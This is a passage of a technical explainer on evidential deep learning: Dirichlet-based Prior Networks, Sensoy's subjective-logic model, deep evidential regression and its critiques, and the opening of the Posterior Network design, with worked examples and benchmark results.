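# Posterior networks and evidential deep learning: predicting uncertainty in a single pass

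## What it means to predict a distribution over predictions

Evidential deep learning is a family of methods in which one neural network outputs, for each input, a distribution over possible predictions instead of a single prediction. Posterior networks, which a group at the Technical University of Munich introduced in 2020, are one branch of it. The methods aim to estimate, in a single run of the network, both which outcome is likely and how much training data supports that estimate. Older methods of estimating that support need several networks or several runs of the same one.

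Most of this work concerns classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Its last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so the outputs are positive and add up to one.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself, so more training data would not remove it. A record of a million tosses of a fair coin, for example, does not help predict the next one. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data should reduce it. *Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) uses a coin toss as an example of the first kind and an image of an unknown object as an example of the second. A network that has learned to tell cats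 from dogs has no basis for classifying a photograph of a tractor, even though the object's identity is not random.

The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are older than machine learning. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces them to a dispute over whether a probability is the stable frequency of an event or a degree of belief. By the 1990s, writers on modelling were using them to split total uncertainty into two parts, and machine learning researchers adopted them in the 2010s. Later surveys still cite Hüllermeier and Waegeman's introduction to the distinction, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019).

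In practice, however, "aleatoric" means irreducible for a given kind of model with given inputs. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, give the example of a die roll, which looks random to anyone who does not track the die's motion. They use it to show that a richer model can make seemingly irreducible noise learnable. They make an exception for quantum events such as radioactive decay, where on the standard theory no richer model helps.

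The split matters because the remedies differ. If a handwritten digit could be either a 0 or a 6, collecting more labelled digits will not resolve the ambiguity. If the image resembles nothing in the training set, labelling more images like it would help, and until then it may be sensible to hand the case to a person. Some authors, such as Malinin and Gales (2018) in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, add a third category, "distributional" uncertainty, which arises when test inputs come from a different source than the training data. They separate this from uncertainty about the network's parameters. Haußmann and colleagues count both as epistemic, which is the more common usage.

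### Why one softmax output cannot express both

Suppose a two-class network returns 50 per cent for each class. The input may lie where the classes overlap, in which case 50/50 is the right answer and plenty of data supports it. Or the training data may have contained nothing like it. Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021), in *Prior and Posterior Networks*, a survey of evidential methods, point out that the output is the same in both cases. Often the output is misleading as well. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, show that a softmax can assign a class a probability of nearly 1 at a point far from the training data, because the logits keep growing in that direction.

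The established remedy is to collect several predictions and use their spread as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train several networks (five by default) on the same data from different random starting weights and average their outputs. Gal and Ghahramani use a single network trained with dropout, which switches off random units. They leave dropout on at prediction time, run the input through many times, and average the outputs. An ensemble of five takes five times as much memory and five times as much computation for both training and prediction. Dropout needs only one training run but still takes many forward passes per input, although a machine with spare capacity can run them in parallel. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in the survey *Uncertainty quantification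 for trustworthy deep learning*, still call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard, but note that their lead narrows once the individual members are properly calibrated. They also find that dropout tends to understate epistemic uncertainty far from the training data.

An ensemble yields a handful of probability vectors, which are a sample from an unseen distribution over probability vectors. Evidential methods try to get the same information from one pass by training a network to output the parameters of such a distribution directly. This is called a second-order distribution, and the standard choice for classification is the Dirichlet.

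### The Dirichlet distribution and its counts

With K classes, a Dirichlet distribution has K positive parameters α₁, …, α_K. It assigns to each probability vector p = (p₁, …, p_K) a density proportional to

p₁^(α₁−1) × p₂^(α₂−1) × … × p_K^(α_K−1).

For three classes, the possible probability vectors fill a triangle. Each corner represents certainty in one class, and the centre represents equal probabilities for all three. The Dirichlet is a probability distribution over this triangle. Under it, the expected probability of class k is αₖ/α₀, where α₀ = α₁ + … + α_K is the total evidence. The variance of pₖ is m(1−m)/(α₀+1), where m = αₖ/α₀, so with the mean held fixed, the distribution becomes more concentrated around it as the total evidence grows.

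The parameters behave like counts because of a property called conjugacy. Take a Dirichlet as the prior belief about a die with K faces, roll the die, and apply Bayes' rule. The updated belief is again a Dirichlet, and its parameters are the old ones plus the number of times each face came up:

αₖ (after) = αₖ (before) + Nₖ.

Under the prior Dir(1,1,1), every probability vector is equally likely. After seven outcomes of the first class, two of the second and none of the third, the posterior is Dir(8,3,1), with total evidence 12 and mean (0.667, 0.25, 0.083). The belief stays at the flat prior until there are observations, and after thousands of them the prior has little effect and the mean is close to the observed frequencies.

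A classifier has no such counts to add, because each photograph is usually unique and so has no earlier labels. An evidential network instead predicts, for each input, how many imaginary observations of each class to add to the prior. These pseudo-counts are the "evidence" in the method's name.

The Dirichlet also lets us state the softmax problem exactly. Malinin and Gales observe that if the Dirichlet's parameters are αₖ = exp(zₖ), where zₖ is the network's logit for class k, then its mean is the softmax output. Logits of (0, 0, 0) give Dir(1,1,1) and logits of (4.605, 4.605, 4.605) give Dir(100,100,100), but the softmax returns one third for every class in both cases, because adding a constant to all the logits cancels in the division. Standard training scores only the softmax output, so it leaves α₀ undetermined.

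Ulmer and colleagues use the Iris data, a small set of petal measurements from three flower species, to illustrate what a Dirichlet output could add. They compared an ensemble of 50 networks, a dropout network run 50 times, and a network with a Dirichlet output. At a test point in an empty region, about equally far from all three species, the ensemble and the dropout network favoured two of the species, while the Dirichlet network gave a nearly uniform density over the triangle. This is only an illustration from one point in a toy dataset, and they warn in their survey that ordinary training does not encourage networks to behave this way.

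### Scores computed from a Dirichlet

Nobody wants to inspect triangles by eye, so papers reduce each Dirichlet to a few numbers. Four recur.

Total evidence, α₀, is the simplest measure of epistemic uncertainty, with low values indicating high uncertainty. Vacuity is K/α₀, which equals 1 for the flat prior and falls towards 0 as evidence accumulates. Neither measure depends on which classes the evidence favours.

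The entropy of the mean measures total uncertainty. Writing mₖ = αₖ/α₀,

H = −Σₖ mₖ ln mₖ.

The entropy of a predicted distribution over K classes is zero when one class has probability 1 and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all classes are equally likely. Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats.

Mutual information measures the epistemic part. It is the entropy of the mean minus the average entropy of the probability vectors that the Dirichlet describes, and that average stands for the aleatoric part. The same subtraction works for an ensemble. If two networks both answer 50/50 on a two-class problem, the entropy of the mean is 0.693 nats, the average entropy is also 0.693, and the mutual information is zero: the networks agree that the case is a toss-up. If one network is certain of the first class and the other of the second, the averaged answer is still 50/50, but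 each member's own entropy is zero, so all 0.693 nats count as epistemic. For a Dirichlet no sampling is necessary, because the average entropy has a closed form:

average entropy = Σₖ mₖ [ψ(α₀+1) − ψ(αₖ+1)].

Here ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. For whole numbers, the difference ψ(n+1) − ψ(m+1) is 1/(m+1) + 1/(m+2) + … + 1/n, so small cases are easy to check by hand. For Dir(1,1,1), the average entropy is 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.833, the entropy of the mean is ln 3 = 1.099, and the mutual information is their difference, 0.265.

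| Dirichlet | Mean | α₀ | Vacuity | Entropy of the mean | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dir(1,1,1) | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 3 | 1 | 1.099 | 0.833 | 0.265 |
| Dir(100,100,100) | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 300 | 0.01 | 1.099 | 1.095 | 0.003 |
| Dir(298,1,1) | (0.993, 0.003, 0.003) | 300 | 0.01 | 0.045 | 0.042 | 0.003 |

Dir(1,1,1) represents ignorance, and Dir(100,100,100) represents a known toss-up, the three-sided version of the fair coin. Their means are identical, so the entropy of the mean is 1.099 for both, but mutual information is about 80 times higher for the first. Each class has a mean probability of one third, with a standard deviation of 0.24 under the first and 0.03 under the second. Dir(298,1,1) represents a confident prediction of the first class. Its mutual information is close to that of the toss-up because both rest on the same amount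 of evidence. Its entropy of the mean is much lower, at 0.045, so both scores are needed to distinguish all three distributions.

In the first row, at complete ignorance, 0.833 of the 1.099 nats are still classed as aleatoric, because a probability vector drawn at random from the triangle is usually far from certain. This split is a convention for dividing the total. Whether a trained network's scores measure what their names suggest is a separate, disputed question.

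For regression, where the target is a quantity, variances replace entropies. Suppose two networks predict 10 and 14, each with a variance of 1. The average variance, 1, is the aleatoric part, and the variance of the two means, 4, is the epistemic part, which gives a total of 5. Haußmann and colleagues give the general rule, the law of total variance.

### Normalizing flows

A probability density fitted to the training data is a natural source of evidence that is high near that data and low elsewhere. The Posterior Network fits such a density with a normalizing flow.

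A flow starts from a simple distribution, typically a bell curve in several dimensions, and bends it into a complicated one through a series of invertible steps, each of them a neural transformation with adjustable parameters. Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, explain the bookkeeping in terms of volume. If a step stretches a small region to twice its size, the same probability now fills twice the space, so the density there halves. Let T be the whole transformation, u a point under the simple density p_u, and x = T(u) the point it lands on. Then

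p(x) = p_u(u) / |det J_T(u)|,

where J_T is the matrix of partial derivatives of T and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which T expands volume around u. In one dimension, doubling a standard bell curve (x = 2u) lowers its peak from 0.399 to 0.199.

To find the density at a point, we run the steps backwards to the simple distribution, take the density there, and correct for the change in volume. The flow is called "normalizing" because this backward direction carries data to a normal distribution. Fitting the flow means adjusting its parameters until the training points have high density. The resulting density always integrates to 1, so raising it in one region must lower it in another. The last layer of an ordinary network has no comparable constraint, so its outputs can be large anywhere.

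### How researchers test uncertainty

A dataset can label each example with its class, but generally not with the correct amount of uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues make this point and test uncertainty indirectly, by checking how well the stated probabilities match observed frequencies and how the network responds to data unlike its training data. Most later papers do the same.

A network is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80 per cent of the predictions it makes with 80 per cent confidence are correct. A calibrated network can still be uninformative. One that answers 50/50 on every item of an evenly split two-class set is perfectly calibrated but useless. The Brier score penalises such uninformative predictions as well as poor calibration. It is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true answer (1 for the correct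 class, 0 for the rest), averaged over classes and test items, and lower is better. If the first of three classes is correct, a prediction of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) scores (0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01)/3 = 0.047, while equal thirds score 0.222. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities.

Both measures depend only on the mean of a Dirichlet. They score Dir(1,1,1) and Dir(100,100,100) identically, so neither can assess the quality of α₀. Researchers assess it with out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. They train a network on one dataset, mix that dataset's test items with items from another, and check whether the unfamiliar items receive higher uncertainty. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, describe this as the most common proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty, reasoning that an input from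 a source absent from the training data is the prototypical case of ignorance. Difficulty varies with the pair of datasets, and benchmarks now distinguish "near" OOD sets, which resemble the training data, from "far" ones.

The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the share of OOD items a detector catches against the share of familiar items it wrongly flags, as the threshold moves. As *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) explains, the area is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD item scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect ranking scores 100 per cent and guessing scores 50. Because the AUROC depends only on the ranking, the proportion of OOD to familiar items in the test set doesn't affect it, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) notes.

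The mix of OOD and familiar items does affect the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR or AUPR). Precision is the share of flagged items that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD items flagged. Suppose a detector catches 80 per cent of OOD items and wrongly flags 10 per cent of familiar ones. With 1,000 of each, it flags 800 correctly and 100 wrongly, for a precision of 89 per cent. With 100 OOD items and 1,000 familiar ones, the same detector flags 80 correctly and 100 wrongly, and its precision drops to 44 per cent. The baseline changes too, because a random detector's AUC-PR equals the share of positives in the test set, as *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) points out. That share is 50 per cent in the first case and 9 per cent in the second. An AUC-PR figure is therefore hard to interpret without the class balance and the choice of positive class.

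A high AUROC on clean data may be weak evidence that a score separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Malinin and Gales trained an ordinary network on the handwritten digits of MNIST and tested it on an equal mix of digits and characters from other alphabets, taken from the Omniglot dataset. The entropy of the softmax output, which blends both kinds of uncertainty, reached an AUROC of 98.8 per cent. They then added heavy random noise to the inputs in both training and testing, which often made the digits ambiguous too. The AUROC for entropy fell to 58.4, not far above chance. Mutual information from a dropout network fell less, from 99.3 to 79.1. Digits without noise are rarely ambiguous, so nearly all the entropy in the clean test comes from unfamiliar inputs, and a score can reach a high AUROC there even if it confuses the two kinds of uncertainty.

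## Networks that output evidence directly, 2018–2020

Three designs from 2018 to 2020 predict a second-order distribution by direct parameterisation, in which the network's last layer outputs the evidence through a function that keeps it positive. Nothing limits the size of the evidence away from the training data. Training is the hard part, because datasets contain no target for the evidence. Each design addresses this with a different loss.

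### Prior Networks

In 2018, Malinin and Gales specified the missing targets by hand. Their Prior Network exponentiates its logits and uses the results as Dirichlet parameters. For a training image, the target is a sharp Dirichlet in the corner of the labelled class. They set its total evidence to 1,000 for the digits of MNIST and 100 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Nearly all of this evidence goes to the labelled class, but each other class gets a small share because a target with all its weight on one corner makes the loss hard to minimise.

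For unfamiliar inputs, the target is the flat distribution Dir(1, …, 1). The network can learn this only from examples, so training needs a second dataset of OOD images. For MNIST, Malinin and Gales fitted a simple generative model to the digits and drew samples with exaggerated variation, which fall at the edge of the familiar region. For CIFAR-10, they used CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other objects.

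The loss measures the distance between output and target with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two densities P and Q, KL(P‖Q) is the average of ln(P/Q) over points drawn from P. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping P and Q generally changes its value. The 2018 paper used KL(target‖model), the "forward" direction, and summed the divergences for training and OOD images. On CIFAR-10 the loss also included cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class.

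Malinin and Gales tested the CIFAR-10 network on three datasets that were not used in training. On SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, it reached an AUROC of 98.5, compared with 90.8 for the entropy of a plain network and 90.6 for dropout. On LSUN, which contains images of scenes, it reached 94.6, compared with 91.4 for the plain network. On TinyImageNet, whose photographs of objects are the most similar to CIFAR-10, it reached 94.6 and the plain network 88.7. Its error rate was slightly higher, at 8.5 per cent instead of 8.0.

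These comparisons used differential entropy as the Prior Network's uncertainty score. This is the entropy of the Dirichlet density itself, and it is highest when the Dirichlet is flat. On the noisy digits from the previous section, where the plain network's entropy nearly failed, differential entropy still reached 99.8. Mutual information from the same Prior Network scored 22.3, far worse than guessing, because it was usually higher for a familiar but noisy digit than for a character from an unknown alphabet.

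### Why the direction of the divergence matters

*Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2019) found a similar inversion on synthetic data and traced it to the forward divergence. To see how it arises, suppose a two-class input is so ambiguous that half of the training images like it carry each label. The 2019 rule sets the target Dirichlet's parameters to β + 1 for the labelled class and 1 for every other class, where β is set by hand. With β = 100, the targets are Dir(101,1) and Dir(1,101), and the network has to output one Dirichlet for both.

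Minimising the average forward KL divergence from the two targets is equivalent to fitting one Dirichlet to an equal mixture of them. That mixture has a peak at each end and almost nothing in between. Forward KL heavily penalises a model that puts little density where the target has some, so the fitted Dirichlet must cover both ends. The best fit is about Dir(0.21, 0.21). Its total evidence is 0.42, below even the flat distribution's 2, although plenty of data shows that the two classes are about equally likely. Its mutual information is 0.46 nats, against 0.19 for the flat target. This would explain why noisy digits looked more unfamiliar than unfamiliar characters.

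The reverse divergence, KL(model‖target), averages over the model's density instead, and the two targets enter through their log densities. Apart from a constant, the log density of a Dirichlet is linear in its parameters, so averaging the log densities amounts to averaging the parameters. The effective target is Dir(51,51), a single narrow peak at 50/50 with total evidence 102, which correctly describes a known toss-up.

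Accuracy improved too. Without any auxiliary loss, the forward divergence gave an error rate of 14.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 and the reverse divergence 7.5, slightly better than a plain network's 8.0. For the harder CIFAR-100, Malinin and Gales report no forward result at all. Their OOD detection results, using mutual information, were as follows (AUROC, per cent):

| Training data | Tested against | Ensemble of five | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
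|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 89.5 | 97.8 | 98.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 93.2 | 91.6 | 95.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 90.3 | 92.4 | 95.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 78.9 | – | 84.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 85.6 | – | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 76.5 | – | 57.8 |

The CIFAR-100 network used TinyImageNet as its OOD training data. It detected LSUN images as OOD perfectly but did little better than chance on CIFAR-10, where the ensemble did much better. Malinin and Gales attribute this failure to the classifier and the choice of OOD data, and call for more work on how to choose that data.

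They also used deliberately altered images as OOD data, training the network to classify them correctly but with low evidence. An attacker who knows the detector must then change the prediction while keeping the evidence high. After 1,000 optimisation steps on CIFAR-10, such attacks had a joint success rate of 0.25 against the Prior Network and 0.5, the maximum, against the other models.

### Sensoy et al.'s model

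In parallel work, Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, did without OOD training data. They started from subjective logic, Audun Jøsang's formalism for reasoning with incomplete evidence. An ordinary probability distribution must divide all its weight among the possible answers. Subjective logic gives each class k a belief mass bₖ and leaves the remainder as an uncertainty mass u, meaning "I do not know":

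u + b₁ + … + b_K = 1.

If eₖ is the evidence for class k, the corresponding Dirichlet has parameters αₖ = eₖ + 1, and the masses are

bₖ = eₖ/α₀ and u = K/α₀.

The uncertainty mass is therefore the vacuity defined in the previous section. Suppose a ten-class model assigns a belief of 0.8 to the first class, zero to the others, and an uncertainty mass of 0.2. Then α₀ = 10/0.2 = 50, the evidence for the first class is 0.8 × 50 = 40, and the Dirichlet is Dir(41,1,…,1).

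Sensoy and colleagues change the network only slightly. They replace the softmax with a function such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, and read the outputs as e₁, …, e_K.

For training they considered two kinds of loss. An inner loss averages the prediction first and then scores it, so only the mean of the Dirichlet counts. An outer loss scores every probability vector that the Dirichlet describes and averages the scores. They tried cross-entropy in both forms but found that it led to excessive belief and less stable training, so they settled on an outer squared error. With mₖ = αₖ/α₀, and yₖ equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, it works out as

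loss = Σₖ (yₖ − mₖ)² + Σₖ mₖ(1 − mₖ)/(α₀ + 1).

The first sum is the error of the mean prediction and the second is the variance of the Dirichlet. If the first of three classes is correct, the flat Dir(1,1,1) has a loss of 0.667 + 0.167 = 0.833, and Dir(8,3,1) has a loss of 0.181 + 0.037 = 0.218. Sensoy and colleagues prove that adding evidence to the correct class always reduces the error term.

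This loss alone does not stop a network from collecting evidence for wrong classes, as long as the correct class has more. They therefore add a penalty that resets the correct class's parameter to 1, which removes the justified evidence, and measures the KL divergence between the resulting Dirichlet and the flat one. For Dir(8,3,1) with the first class correct, the resulting Dirichlet is Dir(1,3,1) and the penalty is 0.625. If the third class is correct, all the evidence is misleading and the penalty is 1.56. The penalty's weight rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the data, so that the network does not settle on outputting no evidence before it has learned anything.

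At full weight, the penalty raises the loss for Dir(8,3,1) with a correct first class to 0.218 + 0.625 = 0.843, slightly more than the flat Dirichlet's 0.833. It also keeps evidence low on ambiguous inputs. If two classes are equally likely, evidence for either is misleading half the time, and the average loss is lowest near Dir(1.12,1.12), however many labels the network sees. The vacuity there is 0.89, close to total ignorance, even when plentiful data show that the classes are equally likely. Reverse-KL training of a Prior Network with β = 100 gives Dir(51,51) in the same situation.

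The two models are nevertheless closely related. Malinin and Gales show in an appendix that the reverse-KL loss consists of β times the outer cross-entropy that Sensoy and colleagues tried, minus the differential entropy of the model's Dirichlet. *Regression Prior Networks* (2020), which extends the Malinin and Gales approach to numerical targets, classifies the Sensoy model as a Prior Network.

Sensoy and colleagues trained a small image network on MNIST and tested it on notMNIST, a set of letters. They also trained on five classes of CIFAR-10 and tested on the other five. Accuracy on the familiar classes was 99.3 per cent for MNIST and 83 per cent for CIFAR. On the same five CIFAR classes, a plain network reached 76 per cent, an ensemble 79 and dropout 84. They reported results for the unfamiliar classes only as curves, which show predictions much closer to maximum entropy than those of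 the ensemble, dropout and other Bayesian baselines. They also gradually rotated a handwritten 1. The softmax network classified it as a 2 with high confidence between about 60 and 100 degrees, while their model's uncertainty rose sharply from about 50 degrees.

The comparison scores every method by the entropy of its mean prediction, because the baselines have no uncertainty mass u. This entropy reflects total uncertainty, so the results show that the model avoids confident predictions on letters, but they do not test whether u separates ignorance from ambiguity.

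### Deep evidential regression

Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, extended the idea to targets that are quantities, such as the distance to an object. An ordinary regression network with uncertainty outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² and treats the target as a draw from that bell curve. The variance describes the noise. To describe ignorance as well, Amini and colleagues put a distribution over μ and σ² themselves, the Normal-Inverse-Gamma:

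σ² ~ Inverse-Gamma(α, β), μ ~ Normal(γ, σ²/ν).

The inverse-gamma is a standard distribution over positive numbers. The Normal-Inverse-Gamma does for a bell curve with unknown mean and variance what the Dirichlet does for class probabilities, and it too is conjugate. The network has four outputs for each target. γ is the predicted value, ν is the number of imaginary observations behind that value, and α and β describe the noise, with α also acting as a count. These outputs give

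aleatoric variance = β/(α − 1), epistemic variance = β/(ν(α − 1)).

For example, with γ = 10, ν = 4, α = 3 and β = 8, the prediction is 10, the aleatoric variance is 4 and the epistemic variance is 1.

Training needs the probability of the observed target under these four numbers. Averaging over all values of μ and σ² gives a Student-t distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal. It has its centre at γ, 2α degrees of freedom (which set the weight of the tails) and a squared width of

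w² = β(1 + ν)/(να).

The main part of the loss is minus the logarithm of this density at the observed target.

Amini and colleagues could not copy the Sensoy penalty, because the KL divergence to a Normal-Inverse-Gamma with zero evidence is undefined. Replacing zero with a tiny amount made the results extremely sensitive to that amount. They used a simpler penalty that multiplies the error by the evidence:

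λ × |y − γ| × (2ν + α).

The loss heavily penalizes large errors made with much evidence, but it does not penalize evidence for accurate predictions. On a toy problem, reducing the penalty's weight λ shrank the uncertainty outside the training range towards zero, and a larger value inflated it. Tuning λ is one of the method's main limitations, according to the paper.

On nine standard regression datasets, the method was compared with dropout and an ensemble of five, and it had the best negative log-likelihood or tied for the best within statistical error. On the Protein dataset, it scored 2.63 against the ensemble's 2.83 (lower is better). Its average errors were similar to the ensemble's. A prediction took about 0.9 milliseconds, compared with more than 3.

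For the larger test, Amini and colleagues trained networks on more than 27,000 indoor images to estimate depth from a single photograph. They then compared the confidence level of the predicted intervals with how often the true depth fell inside them. The calibration error was 0.033 for the evidential network, 0.048 for the ensemble and 0.126 for dropout. On outdoor driving scenes, which none of the networks had been trained on, the evidential network's uncertainty rose about as much as the baselines' did.

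### What the regression loss leaves undetermined

Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, found a flaw in this loss. The network has four outputs, but the Student-t has only three parameters (centre, width and degrees of freedom). The data can determine γ and α, but ν and β only in the combination that sets the width. If ν changes and β changes to compensate, the likelihood of every possible observation stays the same.

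Continuing the example with γ = 10 and α = 3, all four rows below describe exactly the same Student-t distribution, with w² = 3.33:

| ν | β | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 9.90 | 4.95 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 4 | 8.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 5 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 4.55 | 5 |

The likelihood fixes the total at 5 but does not constrain the split, which the method was designed to estimate. Negative log-likelihood, on which the method did best in the benchmarks, therefore cannot be used to check the split.

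The evidence penalty does make the loss differ between the rows, but the data don't affect which row has the lowest loss. The penalty falls as ν falls, so the loss always decreases down the table and reaches its minimum at ν = 0, where the aleatoric variance vanishes and all the uncertainty counts as epistemic.

In practice, trained networks do not reach that point, and their uncertainty often looks sensible. To find out why, Meinert and colleagues repeated Amini and colleagues' toy experiment 50 times from different random starts. They drew 1,000 points from the curve y = x³ between −4 and 4, added noise with a standard deviation of 3, and recorded the network's four outputs throughout training. As in the original, the epistemic estimate was low within the training range and high outside it.

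The recordings suggest that the speed of learning is the cause. The penalty pushes ν down in proportion to the current error, so ν falls further where the network is slow to fit the curve and errors stay large for longer. Once the fit is good, the penalty has little effect and ν barely changes. The optimiser must also adjust α and β to get the width right, which delays ν's fall towards zero. When Meinert and colleagues attached the same kind of penalty to other likelihoods, whose parameters were not coupled in this way, ν collapsed to zero almost at once. The final value of ν therefore mostly reflects how quickly the network learned each region. It may be useful for ranking inputs, but it can't be interpreted as a count or a variance.

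The aleatoric estimate was also wrong. It peaked at about 0.7, while the true standard deviation was 3 everywhere. The width of the Student-t was close to 3. With the observed α near 2, these two figures imply a ν of about 0.03, which in effect means that 0.03 observations supported the prediction, although the network was trained on 1,000 points.

Meinert and colleagues proposed instead using the width w as the aleatoric uncertainty and 1/√ν as the epistemic uncertainty. They also proposed dividing the error in the penalty by w, so that noise alone would not reduce the evidence. Amini and colleagues had already used a similar normalised error in one supplementary test. Meinert and colleagues tested the change on a flat line with one narrow spike, where the noise was ten times larger to the right of the spike than to the left. The network could not fit the spike, so epistemic uncertainty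 should have been high there and equal on both sides. With the original penalty, it was asymmetric because it also reflected the noise. With the normalised error, it was symmetric but varied more from run to run.

The new definitions did not help with depth estimation. When they reran the original code, they found that the old "epistemic" estimate was nearly identical to the width w, which they use to measure noise, and that it identified errors better than 1/√ν. They then trained an ordinary network that outputs only a mean and a variance. With longer training, its standard deviation became less well calibrated but better at separating indoor from outdoor scenes. They suggest that the predicted width is too large wherever the model fits badly, though they call this explanation speculative for such a complex dataset. If they are right, an ordinary network could have achieved much of the method's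 success on this task.

They concede that they cannot fix the underlying problem, and they suspect it is one case of a wider difficulty with training second-order distributions by minimising a loss. They still consider the method a valuable heuristic when high uncertainty only has to trigger a human check, because the exact value then matters less.

### Work on evidential regression since the critique

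Several later papers change the loss. *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) identifies a region of high uncertainty where the gradient shrinks to zero, so the network stops learning from examples there. It adds a penalty term that restores the gradient. *EviDep* (2026), a paper on estimating depression from audio and video, describes related 2024 work by Wu and colleagues, who use a penalty that does not level off to counter the shrinking of evidence during training. Both changes help the network keep learning, but neither description includes a way to determine ν and β separately from the data. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), a physics paper, still lists this degeneracy as a property of the likelihood.

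*ELECTRIC* (2026), on reconstructing CT scans, accepts the critique and changes the interpretation. It treats the four outputs as working quantities that need not be a true Bayesian posterior, and judges them by calibration, by how well they track errors and by the quality of the resulting scans. It also offers an alternative that computes the parameters by a proper conjugate update. The predicted value then becomes

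γ = (ν₀γ₀ + nȳ)/(ν₀ + n),

where ȳ is the average of n observations and the subscript 0 marks the prior. In an update of this kind the new ν is ν₀ + n, so the likelihood no longer has to determine it, provided that n is a real count.

*Probabilistic Dating of Historical Manuscripts via Evidential Deep Regression* (2026) keeps the original Student-t likelihood and 2ν + α penalty. It interprets the aleatoric variance as ambiguity in the scribe's handwriting and the epistemic variance as the model's lack of evidence. In a 2026 review, Haußmann and colleagues warn that the epistemic variance does not always behave like a posterior variance and may not vanish even with infinite data.

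### Objections to direct parameterisation

The flaw in the regression loss concerns how evidence is split on familiar data. Charpentier and colleagues had raised different objections in 2020, mostly against Prior Networks, about what happens on inputs unlike the training data.

They first object to using OOD data for training. Unfamiliar inputs are by definition ones nobody has collected, and they include everything outside the training distribution, so no finite dataset can represent them. The CIFAR-100 network that learned from TinyImageNet and then failed on CIFAR-10 is an example.

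The targets are also arbitrary. Under reverse-KL training, the total evidence for a familiar input is set to β + K whether its class has fifty training images or five thousand, so the "count" does not measure the number of training examples.

Their most general objection is that evidence has no upper limit. Its total over all possible inputs can far exceed the number of training examples. A Prior Network exponentiates its logits, so if a logit grows from 5 to 10 as an input moves away from the data, the evidence for that class grows from 148 to 22,026. Parameters can also fall below 1, as in the forward-KL example, and then they no longer make sense as counts. The objection to unlimited evidence applies equally to the other two designs, neither of which trains on unfamiliar inputs. In their reply to reviewers, Amini and colleagues agreed that their method does not guarantee high epistemic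 uncertainty far from the data, and defended it with experimental results.

Charpentier and colleagues tested the objection on reverse-KL Prior Networks trained on MNIST. One network had random noise as its OOD training data and another had FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. When total evidence was used to separate digits, the positive class, from Japanese characters, the first network had an AUC-PR of 53.8 and the second 78.1. The second scored 100 on clothing, which it had seen in training. They then repeated the test with the Japanese characters' raw pixel values, which go up to 255 instead of 1. Inputs that far from the training data should be easy to detect, but the scores fell to 8.9 and 9.1 because the networks became more confident as the inputs moved further away.

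Their comparison on CIFAR-10 is weaker evidence because it used a poor version of the reverse-KL Prior Network. That network had only random noise as OOD data and classified 64.8 per cent of the images correctly, whereas Malinin and Gales had reached 92.5 per cent with the same type of network and CIFAR-100 as OOD data. The MNIST result does not have this problem, because FashionMNIST is a reasonable choice of OOD data and the network trained with it still failed on the unscaled characters. Charpentier and colleagues concluded that the limit on evidence has to be built into the model, and they proposed computing the evidence from a normalised density.

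## The Posterior Network: evidence from a density, 2020

The Posterior Network (PostNet) outputs one Dirichlet per input in a single pass, like the classifiers before it, but it gets its evidence by estimating how densely the training data of each class surround the input and converting those densities into pseudo-counts. Charpentier and colleagues designed it to work without OOD training data or hand-set evidence targets, and to fall back on the flat prior where there are no training data.

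### From an input to its pseudo-counts

An encoder, which can be any ordinary network, maps the input x to a position z in a latent space that has six dimensions by default. Charpentier and colleagues fit densities in this space rather than to the raw inputs. Flows on full images require a lot of computation and do not reliably detect unfamiliar images. For example, Glow, a flow trained directly on pixels, cannot distinguish CIFAR-10 photographs from SVHN house numbers. A latent space learned for classification is much smaller than the pixel space and keeps mainly the features that matter for the classes.

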